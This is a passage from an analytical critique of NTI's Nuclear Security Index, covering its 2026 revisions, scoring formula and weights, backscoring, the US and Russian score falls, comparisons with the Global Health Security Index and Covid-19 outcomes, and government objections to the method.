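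Expert opinion fills some of the remaining gaps. China's published rules do not specify which checks staff must pass, but specialists on Chinese nuclear policy confirmed that facilities do vet staff. In this case the researchers relied on the specialists and scored practice rather than rules. They could find no expert willing to give an opinion on Israel.

### What NTI changed in 2026

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) revises the Index's questions for every edition. In 2023 it added one question and adjusted a few others. The 2026 changes, listed on NTI's page about the Index, are much more extensive.

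The largest revision was to cybersecurity. The 2023 questions covered the basics, such as whether a site needs a plan for a cyber incident and whether the design basis threat includes hackers. The new ones cover more of security specialists' current concerns, including how operators protect sensitive digital equipment and manage the risk of flaws or back doors in suppliers' products. Two technical experts advised on the revision, one from the American nuclear industry's trade association and one from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory. That is a narrow base for questions put to 50 countries and areas, although a wider international panel advised on the Index as a whole.

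NTI also now gives more credit for rules that require operators to test their security plans and systems regularly and against realistic threats. This change probably matters most for the gap between rules and practice. A site's cameras can be broken even if a rule requires them, but if the site must also stage a mock attack every year, somebody is likely to find out. The researchers still can't see the test results, but they can see whether the rules require a test.

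A third group of questions deals with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain from enrichment through the reactor to the disposal of spent fuel. NTI now asks whether a country has enrichment or reprocessing plants, uses fuel containing plutonium, sends spent fuel abroad for reprocessing, and is making progress on permanent disposal. Reprocessing does make theft easier, because it turns plutonium that is too radioactive to steal into plutonium that a thief could carry. But reprocessing is long-standing energy policy in France, and a French official could fairly say that a well-guarded plant is not a security lapse. NTI is therefore judging whether a country should do these things as well as how carefully it does them.

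The last changes respond to wars in which armies have attacked or seized nuclear plants. Governments now get credit for ratifying Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, and for supporting the IAEA's seven principles for keeping nuclear plants safe and secure during an armed conflict. Like other treaty questions, the one about the protocol doesn't measure how a country behaves. Russia has ratified the protocol, and Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in 2022.

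NTI has also changed how it measures conflict. In 2023, an EIU analyst rated armed conflict and violent unrest for a country as a whole, so fighting in a remote border province lowered the score as much as fighting next to a reactor. For 2026, the researchers used two outside sources, the Heidelberg Institute's Conflict Barometer and the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data dataset, which records where individual clashes take place. They mapped the events and scored countries by how close the violence came to nuclear facilities. This is a clear improvement because it replaces an analyst's opinion with evidence that outsiders can check more easily, and it didn't require access to any secret site.

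### What the answers reveal

Simple questions can reveal surprising gaps. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that, of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or vulnerable facilities, only 26 require staff to report suspicious behaviour and only 12 require a cybersecurity assessment every year. Thirty-three require joint exercises between a site's own guards and the police, soldiers or emergency services who would come to help, and 21 require them annually. Since 2023, no country has added a joint-exercise requirement, and only Finland and Switzerland have made theirs annual.

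A parliament or regulator could close these gaps within a year or two at little cost, so the findings are useful even to a reader who distrusts the overall scores. They can also show slow progress. Physics Today's *Nuclear theft and sabotage threats remain high, report warns* (2018) reported that a third of the 45 countries and areas with nuclear material or facilities lacked even the most basic protections against cyberattack. The 2026 figure on yearly assessments covers a stricter requirement, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but cybersecurity is still a weak spot.

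The numbers show which countries require joint exercises, not which countries hold them. France, Slovakia and Belarus, which all get a large share of their electricity from nuclear power, have no rule on such exercises, though France may well hold them anyway. The scores for preventing insider threats call for the same caution. In 2023, the median score among countries and areas with nuclear facilities fell to a record low of 34 out of 100. NTI attributed the fall to weaker vetting in France and Ukraine, so changes in two countries lowered the median, while improvements in Chile, Finland, Japan, Norway and Romania did not move it.

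NTI has also compared its scores with other ratings. Among the 22 material-holding countries in 2023, the score for securing materials had a correlation of 0.89 with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality, 0.87 with the Global Peace Index and 0.76 with income per person. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always move together.) NTI takes this to mean that countries with better regulation tend to look after nuclear material better. It may be right, but part of the correlation is built in, because the Risk Environment category already includes the quality of government and the level of conflict. A sceptic could also say that the Index largely measures how rich, peaceful and well run a country is. Settling this would require comparing the scores with actual security failures.

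### Y-12 and Doel

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States keeps much of its highly enriched uranium. They walked to the building that stores the uranium, painted slogans on the outer wall, splashed it with blood and hit it with a hammer until a guard arrived.

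The Energy Department's inspector general reported on the break-in a month later. The activists had set off alarms, but the guards were slow to respond. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been out of order for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. Federal officials at the site told investigators that they had been instructed to judge whether the contractor got its job done, not to look into how. The last barrier kept the activists out of the building, but the break-in did not test it against thieves.

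Six months earlier, the United States had ranked thirteenth out of 32 countries in the first edition of the Index. Security Magazine reported that it was tied with Belgium and would have ranked second but for its number of nuclear sites. On rules, treaties and stability, it looked like one of the safest countries in the world. The United States had plenty of rules, but people at Y-12 failed to follow them. A rater could not have learned about the camera problem at Y-12 by reading the regulations.

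NTI never claimed to know about the camera, and it acknowledged this in its first report. The number of sites, which lowered the American score, was at least the right kind of warning, since a country with many sites has more places where something can go wrong. But Y-12 was one of the country's most important uranium stores, and if strict rules did not keep the cameras working there, it is hard to be confident about what they achieve elsewhere.

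The Doel case is harder to compare. In August 2014 somebody drained the lubricating oil from a steam turbine at the Belgian power station, and the turbine overheated and was badly damaged. The second edition of the Index, NTI (2014), had come out seven months earlier and covered only theft, so it had no score for sabotage. The closest score was its rating of Belgium on theft.

The theft ranking did cover insiders, and the Doel saboteur was almost certainly one. If the plant had scored perfectly on those questions, vetting might have prevented the sabotage. A rule that people must work in pairs probably wouldn't have, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) asks about a plant's inner areas, and a turbine usually stands outside them. NTI suggests that the failure to charge anyone points to poor arrangements for reporting suspicious colleagues. That is possible, but detectives can fail to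 find proof even in a workplace with excellent reporting, and NTI seems to be interpreting the incident through the questions it already asks.

Two incidents can't validate or refute a rating of more than 20 countries, even though both count against it. A proper test would need a complete list of security failures in every country, which doesn't exist. The known failures are also a biased sample, and counting them would make the most open countries look the most careless. The United States and Belgium investigated theirs largely in public, but a guard force in Russia, Pakistan or North Korea may have failed more seriously without anyone abroad knowing.

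### The Global Health Security Index and Covid-19

A pandemic offers a better test because it reaches every country and causes deaths that people can count. In October 2019, NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, with the EIU again doing the research. It rated 195 countries on how ready they were to prevent, detect and respond to an epidemic. The method was similar to that of the nuclear Index. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions, many of them about whether a country had a certain law, plan or laboratory, and turned the answers into a score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, and New Zealand came thirty-fifth with 54.

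The first cases of Covid-19 appeared about two months later. On 26 February 2020 President Donald Trump held up the ranking at a White House press conference as proof that the country was ready. By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded more than 800,000 deaths from the disease and New Zealand about 50.

Several teams then compared the scores with outcomes across many countries. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) ranked the rich countries of the OECD on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, and found little agreement with their ranks for preparedness. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) compared the scores with deaths per million up to 1 July of that year. They found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries that scored as better prepared tended to have slightly more deaths rather than fewer. The share of old people in the population predicted deaths much better than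 the score did.

That is less damning than it sounds, because rich countries have older people, who are far more likely to die of Covid-19, and they also test more and register more deaths. Better reporting would make open countries look careless about nuclear security in the same way. A fair comparison has to adjust for both age and reporting, and two later studies tried to.

The larger study appeared in *The Lancet* in 2022. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, using infection estimates adjusted for missed cases and death rates among the infected adjusted for age. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor other measures of preparedness had a meaningful link with the results, but trust did. The researchers calculated that there might have been 40 per cent fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted each other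 as much as people in Denmark do, assuming that trust was the cause.

The best evidence for the Global Health Security Index came in 2023 from Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, in *BMJ Global Health*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, which include people who died of Covid-19 without a test. After adjusting for age and income, they found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. The coefficient was −0.21 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08), so the link was unlikely to be chance. But they found it only with estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, and not with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Several of the researchers also worked on the Index. That is no reason to dismiss the study, whose design deals with the main faults of the early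 ones, but the result is not firm because it depends on the choice of death estimates.

The makers had already replied to the early criticism in 2020. They pointed out that the average score was only about 40 and that their report had called no country fully prepared, so ranking first did not mean being fully prepared. They also noted that the United States had come 175th out of 195 on access to healthcare and had done very badly on public confidence in government, and both weaknesses plainly mattered later. They mainly argued that the Index measures a country's capacities and cannot predict whether its leaders will use them.

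The first two points are fair, and they suggest that the individual answers were more informative than the total. The last is true but harder to accept as a defence, because most people look at a ranking of preparedness to learn how countries will do when something happens. NTI could make the same argument about Y-12, where the United States had the rules and equipment but didn't use them properly.

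Rules probably have more effect on the security of a nuclear site than on the spread of a pandemic. A uranium store's security depends on a few hundred employees whom a regulator can inspect and dismiss, while the spread of a virus depends on whether millions of people follow advice. Nobody has the data to show how large the difference is.

The GHS Index's makers kept their approach. In the second worldwide edition, published in December 2021, the United States ranked first again, with a score of about 76. The index continues, now with Brown University as a partner and a separate edition for Africa in 2026.

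## Turning answers into scores and comparing editions

The separate answers in the Global Health Security Index were more useful than the total, but newspapers and presidents quote totals. They also quote totals from NTI's nuclear Index, so it matters how the researchers turn 74 answers into one number for each material-holding country. The arithmetic is simple enough to repeat in a spreadsheet. The formula and weights below come from NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology Theft and Sabotage* for the 2023 edition, and the 2026 changes to the questions may have altered some of the weights.

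### The formula

NTI groups related questions into an indicator, such as cybersecurity or corruption, and related indicators into a category. The researchers start by adding up a country's points for an indicator and comparing them with the maximum:

indicator score = (points earned ÷ points available) × 100

Cybersecurity has six questions worth eight points in all, so a country with six points scores 75. Voluntary Commitments is an exception, with nine one-point questions on matters such as giving money to the IAEA's security fund. NTI caps the total at six, so a government can miss three points and still get full marks.

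Each indicator has a weight within its category, and the category score is the weighted sum:

category score = sum of (indicator score × indicator weight)

For Quantities and Sites, Australia scored 100 for the size of its stock, 100 for sites and transport, and 75 for whether the stock was growing or shrinking. With weights of 37.6, 37.6 and 24.8 per cent, its category score was 94.

The researchers then rescale each category, using the lowest and highest scores among the countries in the same ranking:

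rescaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) × 100

In NTI's Australian example the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 100, so rescaling changes nothing. It would matter a lot in a category where no country scores 0 or 100. Suppose the worst country has 20, the best has 95, and a country in between has 60. Rescaling turns the 60 into 53. If the worst country then improves to 35, the middle country's rescaled score drops to 42 even though its rules haven't changed. In a category worth 19 per cent of the total, that lowers its overall score by more than two points.

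NTI also writes that 0 and 100 stand for the lowest and highest possible scores under its criteria, which would rule this out. The two descriptions agree only if at least one country has the lowest possible score and another has the highest. Fixed end points would be safer, since a government should not lose points just because another country improves.

Finally, the researchers multiply each category score by the category's weight and add up the results:

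overall score = sum of (category score × category weight)

### The weights

The table gives the 2023 weights in per cent. The rows in bold are categories, whose weights add up to 100 in each ranking. The rows under each category are its indicators, with weights that show their share of the category. Some columns add up to 99 or 101 because NTI rounded the weights.

| | Theft ranking | Support ranking | Sabotage ranking |
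|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantities and Sites** | **19** | – | **5** |
| Quantities of material | 38 | – | – |
| Sites and transport | 38 | – | 100 (sites only) |
| Stock growing or shrinking | 25 | – | – |
| **Security and Control Measures** | **27** | – | **30** |
| On-site protection | 20 | – | 22 |
| Control and accounting | 12 | – | 14 |
| Insider threats | 18 | – | 20 |
| Transport security | 12 | – | – |
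| Response to an attack | 12 | – | 14 |
| Cybersecurity | 16 | – | 18 |
| Security culture | 10 | – | 12 |
| **Global Norms** | **19** | **45** | **23** |
| Treaties | 33 | 40 | 33 |
| Voluntary commitments | 22 | 34 | 22 |
| Assurances to other countries | 27 | – | 27 |
| IAEA circulars | 18 | 26 | 18 |
| **Domestic Commitments and Capacity** | **19** | **30** | **23** |
| Resolution 1540 | 25 | 43 | 25 |
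| Nuclear security legislation | 33 | 57 | 33 |
| Independent regulator | 41 | – | 42 |
| **Risk Environment** | **16** | **25** | **19** |
| Political stability | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Effective government | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Corruption | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Illicit activities (terrorism, crime) | 25 | 25 | 25 |

NTI and Economist Impact set these weights after long discussions with the international panel of experts. The panel treated the rankings differently. A country with no material can help mainly by joining treaties and passing laws, so Global Norms makes up nearly half of its score.

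It is hard to see from the table how much a government gains by changing one answer, because a question's value also depends on how many other points its indicator has. Multiplying through gives these values for the theft ranking, as long as rescaling makes no difference:

| Change | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|
| The regulator becomes independent | 7.8 |
| The legal framework for the Amended CPPNM goes from no points to full points | 4.2 |
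| The country hosts its first IAEA security mission and publishes the full report | 1.4 |
| The rules begin to require physical protection at nuclear sites | 1.1 |
| An analyst improves the country's corruption rating by one step | 1.0 |
| The stock of material falls by one band | 0.9 |
| The country ratifies the Amended CPPNM | 0.9 |
| The country makes one more voluntary commitment, if it has fewer than six | 0.7 |
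| The rules add a requirement for a cybersecurity assessment | 0.5 |
| The rules begin to require staff to report suspicious behaviour | 0.4 |

Some of these values are odd. An independent regulator counts about eighteen times as much as a duty to report suspicious colleagues, although NTI attributes nearly all known thefts and sabotage to insiders. One step on an analyst's corruption scale counts about as much as having any rule that requires physical protection. Hosting a security mission and publishing its full report counts less than a fifth as much as an independent regulator.

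The panel may well have wanted the regulator to count for this much, since a regulator enforces all the other rules. But the number is also partly a result of how NTI arranged the questions. The regulator has its own indicator with a single question, so one answer carries the whole 41 per cent, while the duty to report is one of eleven points in the insider indicator. Raters should work out a list like the one above before publishing, to see what their framework rewards.

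The same answer can also be worth much more in another ranking. In the support ranking, ratifying the Amended CPPNM earns 2.6 points, and a full legal framework for it earns 11.4. A small country with no nuclear industry could gain 14 points by ratifying it and passing one set of laws.

### Changing the weights

Users who disagree with the panel's weights can change them in the spreadsheet, and in 2023 NTI supplied three alternative sets. NTI also links to data models for the 2026 edition on a site run by Economist Enterprise.

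One alternative, called neutral weights, gives the five categories the same weight. Another, called equal weights, gives each of the 21 indicators the same weight. NTI describes both as simple and free of subjective judgement, and adds that they assume everything matters equally. But with equal weights, a category with more indicators counts for more, so the people who decided how finely to divide each subject would in effect have chosen the weights. Security and Control Measures, with seven indicators, would make up a third of the score, while Quantities and Sites, with three, would make up a seventh.

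The last alternative uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of indicators along which countries differ most. It gives little weight to an indicator that does not vary with the others. In the theft ranking, it gives no weight to the size of the stock, only 3 per cent to Quantities and Sites as a whole, and 40 per cent to Security and Control Measures. NTI includes these weights for specialists and warns against using them to judge countries, because the method does not account for the fact that a thousand tonnes of uranium is more dangerous than one kilogram.

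Here is Australia's 2023 theft score under the panel's weights and two of the alternatives. Each cell shows how many points the category adds.

| Category | Australia's mark | Panel's weights | Neutral weights | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and Sites | 94 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 2.8 |
| Security and Control Measures | 89 | 24.0 | 17.8 | 35.6 |
| Global Norms | 96 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
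| Domestic Commitments and Capacity | 100 | 19.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Risk Environment | 89 | 14.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| **Overall** | | **93** | **94** | **92** |

Australia's score hardly changes under different category weights, because all five of its marks lie between 89 and 100 and its total must stay within that range.

A country with uneven marks is much more sensitive to the choice of weights. A hypothetical country might match Australia on treaties, laws and political risk and score 100 for Security and Control Measures, but get only 50 for Quantities and Sites because it has a large stock spread over many sites. It would score 88 under the panel's weights, five points behind Australia, and 87 under neutral weights, seven points behind. Under principal components it would score 95, three points ahead of Australia. That change could move it several places in a table of 22 countries.

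The United States was in roughly this position in 2012, when its number of sites moved it from second place to thirteenth. Either rank is defensible, depending on whether the score should measure a government's effort or the danger that remains despite it. An American official could reasonably argue that a country should not lose marks for a stockpile it built in the Cold War and now guards strictly, and NTI could reply that more sites mean more chances of a theft.

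Any government that dislikes its rank can probably find weights that improve it, but publishing the model lets everyone else see how strange those weights would have to be.

### Why old scores change

NTI revises its questions for every edition, and the theft ranking grew from 18 indicators in 2012 to 21 in 2020. Comparing the scores published in different editions would mix changes in countries with changes in the questions, so NTI rescores all the earlier editions under the newest framework, a process it calls backscoring.

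The question about declaring civil nuclear material shows why backscoring is necessary. In 2020 a country got full marks if it had published a report on its stocks within the past year. In 2023 full marks required regular reports on both highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. A country that published its plutonium figures every year but not its uranium figures therefore went from two points out of two to three out of four without changing what it did. Backscoring changes the 2020 score to three out of four as well, so the country does not appear to have got worse.

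When the researchers rescore an old edition, they try to use only information that was available at the time, which for the 2020 edition means between July 2019 and March 2020. Some answers are easy to date. A country that subscribed to INFCIRC/908, the circular on insider threats, in 2017 gets the point for 2018 and 2020 but not for 2016. When the researchers couldn't tell whether a rule already existed, they asked the government. If that wasn't possible, they made "reasonable assumptions", based for instance on whether the country had changed its cybersecurity rules in recent years.

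Under these assumptions, if a country has a rule today and shows no sign of a recent change, the researchers will tend to credit it with the rule in earlier years too. That may hide some real improvements, but the opposite assumption would show improvements that never happened, which is worse for a rating meant to measure progress. The rewritten cybersecurity questions of 2026 must have made scoring earlier years harder, since the researchers had to work out which countries already had rules on suppliers' software years ago.

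Backscoring also corrects mistakes. For the 2023 edition, the researchers changed some old answers because they had missed a law, new information had come out, or they now disagreed with the earlier judgement. Some governments contradicted what they had told NTI in previous years. The researchers asked them to explain, and did more research if they got no answer.

As a result, a country has both the score NTI originally published for a given year and a recalculated score for that year from each later edition. NTI tells users not to compare the old published figures with new ones, and to take every year's score from the latest model instead. This advice is correct, but it has a drawback that NTI can do little about. A minister who announced a score of 80 in 2020 may find that the official score for that year is now 77, and a journalist who compares the old press release with the latest score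 may report a change that never happened. A rater should always print the recalculated figure next to the new one and label it as recalculated.

### Why the American score fell by ten points

The United States' score of 76 before its fall is one of these ambiguous figures. SBS (2026) calls it the score from the previous survey, which could mean the score NTI published in 2023 or one it has recalculated since. It is almost certainly the recalculated score, because NTI backscores previous editions so that it can compare them. A claim that no country has fallen further also makes sense only if all the earlier changes are on the same scale.

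Any question that NTI introduced in 2026 counts in both the 76 and the 66. For example, NTI now asks about Additional Protocol I, the treaty on attacks in wartime. The United States has never ratified the treaty, so it loses credit in both years, and the question contributes nothing to the ten-point fall.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the biggest reason is the eroded independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants. In *How the NRC lost its independence*, Camacho (2026) reports for E&E News that in about a year, President Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner, transferred some of the commission's authority to the Department of Energy, required the White House to review all its draft rules, and replaced its chair. According to SBS, the administration's Department of Government Efficiency also cut about a tenth of the commission's staff.

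If NTI kept the 2023 question on the regulator and its weight, and the researchers changed the American answer from yes to no, that change took 7.8 points off the score, more than three-quarters of the fall. It would also explain why the fall was the largest in the Index's history. Few other single answers could move a country's score even half as far, so any country whose regulator lost its independence would have been a candidate for that record. If all 21 indicators had equal weights, the same change would have taken off 4.8 points, and the American score would have dropped by about seven points instead of ten.

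About two points remain unaccounted for. NTI also mentions that the United States suspended international cooperation, but gives no figure for the effect. The cap on voluntary commitments makes that effect hard to trace. A country that had all nine commitments in 2023 could drop three without losing any points, and would then lose about 0.7 points for each further one it dropped. The United States was among the most active countries in this field, so the Index may well understate how much the country has withdrawn.

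The theft ranking arguably gives the NRC too much weight, because most American weapons-usable material belongs to the nuclear weapons programme, where the Department of Energy and the armed forces set the security rules. The guards at Y-12, for example, never answered to the NRC. White House control over the commission's rules therefore makes little direct difference to how well the United States protects most of its plutonium and uranium. It matters more for the country's roughly ninety power reactors, and so for the sabotage ranking, where the regulator was worth 9.7 points in 2023.

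NTI's case is stronger if the score describes a country's whole system of oversight. An independent regulator can refuse a request from industry or from the president, and other countries used the NRC as a model when they set up their own. Losing that independence is serious even if nothing has yet gone wrong at any site. But the evidence does not support concluding from a score of 66 that American bomb material is easier to steal than it was in 2023.

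NTI's *Restore forward progress on nuclear security* reports that the median score of countries holding weapons-usable nuclear material fell by 2.5 points in 2023. NTI found this alarming because the median had never fallen before.

### Russia's seven points

Russia's score fell from 54 to 47. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) attributes this mainly to Russia suspending important international cooperation and producing more weapons-usable material. SBS reports that NTI estimates Russia has made about 4,000 kilograms of this material since 2023, enough for more than 300 weapons.

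The new material probably lowered Russia's score less than one would expect. Russia already held hundreds of tonnes, so four more would not normally change its band for quantity. Under the 2023 weights, it could lose at most 4.7 points on the question of whether its stock is growing, and it had probably lost some of those before, since its stock was already growing in 2023. At least two of the seven points, and perhaps most of them, must therefore have come from elsewhere. The lost cooperation is the obvious candidate, though changes in Russia's fuel cycle could also have affected its score through NTI's new questions on reprocessing and plutonium fuel.

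This shows a weakness of bands, which is that a country with an enormous stock can add a lot of material with little or no effect on its score. Four new tonnes would be alarming in Norway or Japan but are a very small increase for Russia, even though a thief could make just as many bombs from them there.

### What a difference of a few points means

One wrong figure can change a country's rank. If the 2012 scale resembled the later one, the error in Norway's stock would have shifted its score in the first edition by about one point, which was enough to move it down a place. Norway had nothing to hide, and NTI corrected the figure. For Israel, Pakistan or North Korea, where nobody outside the government knows the true amount, a similar error could remain in the table for years.

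NTI publishes scores as whole numbers, and ties are common, which suggests that it ranks countries on the rounded scores. If so, countries with 92.6 and 93.4 would tie at 93, while a country with 92.4 would rank below them at 92, even though its score is closer to 92.6 than 93.4 is. A tie therefore means little more than that the countries' scores are close.

A one-point gap between two countries can come from a single answer, sometimes one the researchers decided by judgement, and a gap of two or three points may come from two or three such answers. A cautious reader would treat countries that close as equal, and would compare their individual answers before calling either more secure. Governments like to advertise a place near the top, but the method usually can't establish the correct order of the first few countries.

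Even a larger gap may depend on one doubtful source. North Korea came last in 2026 with 25 points, and Iran was next to last with 31. In 2023, the index used a rating of military equipment as a proxy for on-site protection in both countries. The difference between the lowest and highest possible ratings was worth 4.3 points of the overall score, which is most of the gap between the two countries in 2026. Both are certainly at the bottom of the table, but it is less clear which one guards its material worse.

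A difference of twenty points or more between scores is meaningful, but it may not reflect anything specific to nuclear material. Across the 22 countries, the 2023 theft scores have a correlation of 0.89 with the World Bank's rating of regulatory quality, so in a simple statistical sense that rating accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the scores (0.89² ≈ 0.79). A general measure of how well countries are governed could reproduce the rough order of the table without any information about nuclear security.

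The nuclear research is still useful despite this correlation, because no general measure of government quality would show a government that it has no rule on cyber assessments. But the total adds less new information than you would expect from 74 questions, and the interesting countries are those that score well above or below what their general quality of government would predict. Anyone with the spreadsheet can set the weight of Risk Environment to zero to see how much of the correlation is not simply built into the index.

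## Checking scores with governments and answering their objections

One wrong answer can change a country's rank, and that country's officials are the most likely to notice it. NTI therefore shows governments the draft answers for their countries before it publishes an edition, a step it calls data confirmation.

### What governments receive

For the 2023 edition, NTI and Economist Impact contacted the 49 countries and areas in the theft ranking, the sabotage ranking or both, and NTI sent each of them forms with its draft scores. An official could accept a score, or reject it, propose another answer and justify it. The researchers reviewed the replies and asked for clarification when one was unclear, but they made the final decision. Governments had three and a half months to respond, from early December 2022 to mid-March 2023. After the 2016 edition, NTI had planned to give them six to eight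 weeks, with briefings for their representatives in Washington. The extra time probably helps, since one form can need answers from a regulator, the police and several ministries.

The other 127 countries, which appear only in the support ranking, were not part of this process in 2023. Their scores depend mostly on treaty records and the EIU's risk ratings, so their governments have less new information to give the researchers.

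In 2012, more than half of the 32 material-holding countries checked their data. In 2023, 26 of the 49 countries and areas replied, but only 10 of the 22 material-holding countries did.

| Group in 2023 | Contacted | Replied | No official reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed countries | 9 | 1 (Britain) | China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, United States |
| Other material-holding countries | 13 | 9 | Belarus, Iran, Kazakhstan, South Africa |
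| Countries and areas with vulnerable facilities only | 27 | 16 | Algeria, Armenia, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco, Peru, Poland, Slovakia, Ukraine, Uzbekistan |

The check is therefore weakest for the countries that hold most of the material. The United States and Russia hold about four-fifths of it, and neither replied. The share of replies was also lower among material-holding countries partly because several of the countries most willing to answer had left the theft ranking. Ten countries had left it since 2012, and eight of them still received forms in 2023 because of their reactors. Five of those eight replied: Argentina, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico and Sweden.

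NTI writes that China took part in data confirmation "beginning in 2020", but leaves it off the list of official replies for 2023. China may have stopped after one edition, or helped the researchers informally.

Data confirmation also has a bias that NTI can't easily remove. Officials have more reason to report errors that lower their country's score than errors that raise it, so checking tends to raise the scores of countries that reply relative to those that don't. NTI could measure the effect by publishing how many answers changed after a reply, and in which direction.

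### Credit for rules that nobody outside can read

Some governments classify part of their security rules. When the researchers found nothing public on a question, they asked the government whether it had a relevant rule. The government decided how much to tell them. The researchers could take its answer into account in the final score, so a country can earn a point for a regulation that no outsider has read.

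This is a sensible compromise, because a rating that accepted only published rules would press governments to publish information that should stay secret. But it weakens one of the main advantages of yes-or-no questions, that a second team can check the answers. NTI has not published a standard of proof for these cases, so the credit depends on the government's explanation and the researchers' judgement. Official answers are also not always reliable. In 2023, a few governments contradicted what they had told NTI in earlier years. A rater who accepts such answers should at least mark them in the published data, so readers can see which points rest on a government's word.

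### The rule for silence

A missing reply has little effect on the score of a country such as France, because researchers can read its published regulations. If a government neither publishes its rules nor answers the form, NTI's researchers use a substitute measure, such as the rating of the country's armed forces, or give a score of zero. NTI argues that low scores are appropriate in these cases because a lack of information reduces public and international confidence in a country's security.

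The best argument for the rule is that it removes an incentive for secrecy. If NTI ignored the questions it couldn't answer and averaged the rest, a government with weak regulations on staff vetting could raise its score by classifying them. Neighbouring countries would then know less about a danger that could reach them. A government can also easily avoid at least part of the penalty by telling the researchers that a regulation exists without publishing its text.

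The case against the rule comes mainly from two Indian researchers, Sastry and Nayan (2012), in *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security*. They wrote for the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, which India's Ministry of Defence funds, though a disclaimer says the institute's publications don't necessarily reflect its views or the government's. They argue that NTI confused a lack of data with a lack of security, and that missing data is no evidence of poor security. In their view, researchers should not rank a country if they have no information about its system, and NTI should have put such countries in a separate category.

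Some governments also defend secrecy. China, India, Israel and Pakistan do not publish the size of their stockpiles because the numbers affect nuclear deterrence. If the figures were public, a country with a small arsenal might face pressure at home to match a larger rival. India's government and a former head of its Department of Atomic Energy both said that transparency and nuclear security contradict each other. NTI wrote in its first report that it was not asking states to reveal anything that would compromise security, but it did ask them to publish their general regulations, declare their stocks and make reviews by foreign experts routine.

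Sastry and Nayan are right on the logic. A zero for missing data reflects what outsiders know, but most people who see it in a security ranking will take it as a measure of the country's security. The effect is sizeable. Under the 2023 weights, Israel lost 3.2 points of its overall score because it got no credit for stocktaking rules that the researchers thought it probably had. It lost another 1.1 because NTI withheld the fifth point for on-site protection. NTI also scores openness directly, in an indicator worth 5.1 points that covers published regulations, declared stocks and visits by outside reviewers. So a secretive country loses points for secrecy in that indicator and again wherever the researchers lack an answer, and NTI gives much the same reason for both deductions.

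The substitute measures cause the opposite problem, because they can reward secrecy, which the rule for silence was meant to prevent. A country gets two of the five points for on-site protection if its published rules require physical protection and a design basis threat but no reviews or tests, while a country that publishes nothing can get four if it has a modern army.

A separate category for secretive countries would be worse, though. Any government that disliked its rank could drop out of the ranking by refusing to answer, and North Korea would no longer come last. It would be better to print a range for each country, counting every doubtful answer as a no for the low end and as a yes for the high end. The doubt about Israel's stocktaking rules would then widen its range by 3.2 points. Readers could see how much of a low score came from secrecy, and a government could narrow its range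 by disclosing more.

### Other objections from New Delhi

The first edition ranked India 28th out of 32, one place below China and two below Russia, and above only Vietnam, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. The Times of India ran a headline placing India "at bottom" of a "nuclear safety index", but India was not last and the index measures nuclear security. Sastry and Nayan published a short critique on 24 January 2012, NTI replied three days later, and Sastry and Nayan published a longer paper on 9 April. They say they were examining the method and were not concerned with India's low rank.

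Sastry and Nayan thought NTI's reply relied too much on reputation, because it pointed to the EIU's record and analysts and to the independent panel. They answered that a respected name does not make a method sound, which is fair. NTI had a better defence, since it had published the scoring model for anyone to test.

Sastry and Nayan asked why NTI set its threshold at one kilogram when a bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium. NTI replied that the figure came from the IAEA's INFCIRC/225. Sastry and Nayan answered that NTI was using the IAEA's standards selectively, and that a terrorist collecting small amounts from several countries would also have reason to visit those with less than a kilogram. The second point is correct, but it applies to any threshold, and one of 8 kilograms would have left out more of the countries where such a terrorist could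 collect material.

They also objected that NTI ignored dirty bombs, which many specialists considered more likely than a nuclear explosion. NTI agreed that the threat was real but said it needed "a substantially different set of security requirements". Eight years later it added the unscored assessment of radioactive sources. NTI also came to cover more countries that had reactors but little or no bomb material. Sastry and Nayan had named 15 that were missing from the list of 32, while insisting that they were not proposing another way to group countries, and 12 of the 15 were in the sabotage ranking by 2023. NTI had its own reasons for both changes, but the critics had noticed real gaps.

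The Index gives a country fewer points for having more material in more places. Sastry and Nayan argued that a government opening new sites normally adds guards too, and that raters should look for governments that don't. They also warned that the Index would seem hostile to nuclear energy, a worry that is more reasonable now than in 2012 because NTI added questions on reprocessing and plutonium fuel in 2026. But their paper goes too far in saying that NTI assumes a country's capacity for security is fixed. NTI scores rules on guarding separately, so a country that adds both sites and strict rules loses points in one category and can gain them in another.

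**Corruption.** Sastry and Nayan claim that in developing countries the nuclear establishment is insulated from the rest of the government, so national corruption reveals little about it. They also object that the index scored corruption from 0 to 4 but the presence of groups seeking nuclear material only from 0 to 2. NTI replied that after a long discussion it had chosen to use the EIU's existing risk data, which Sastry and Nayan found unsatisfactory.

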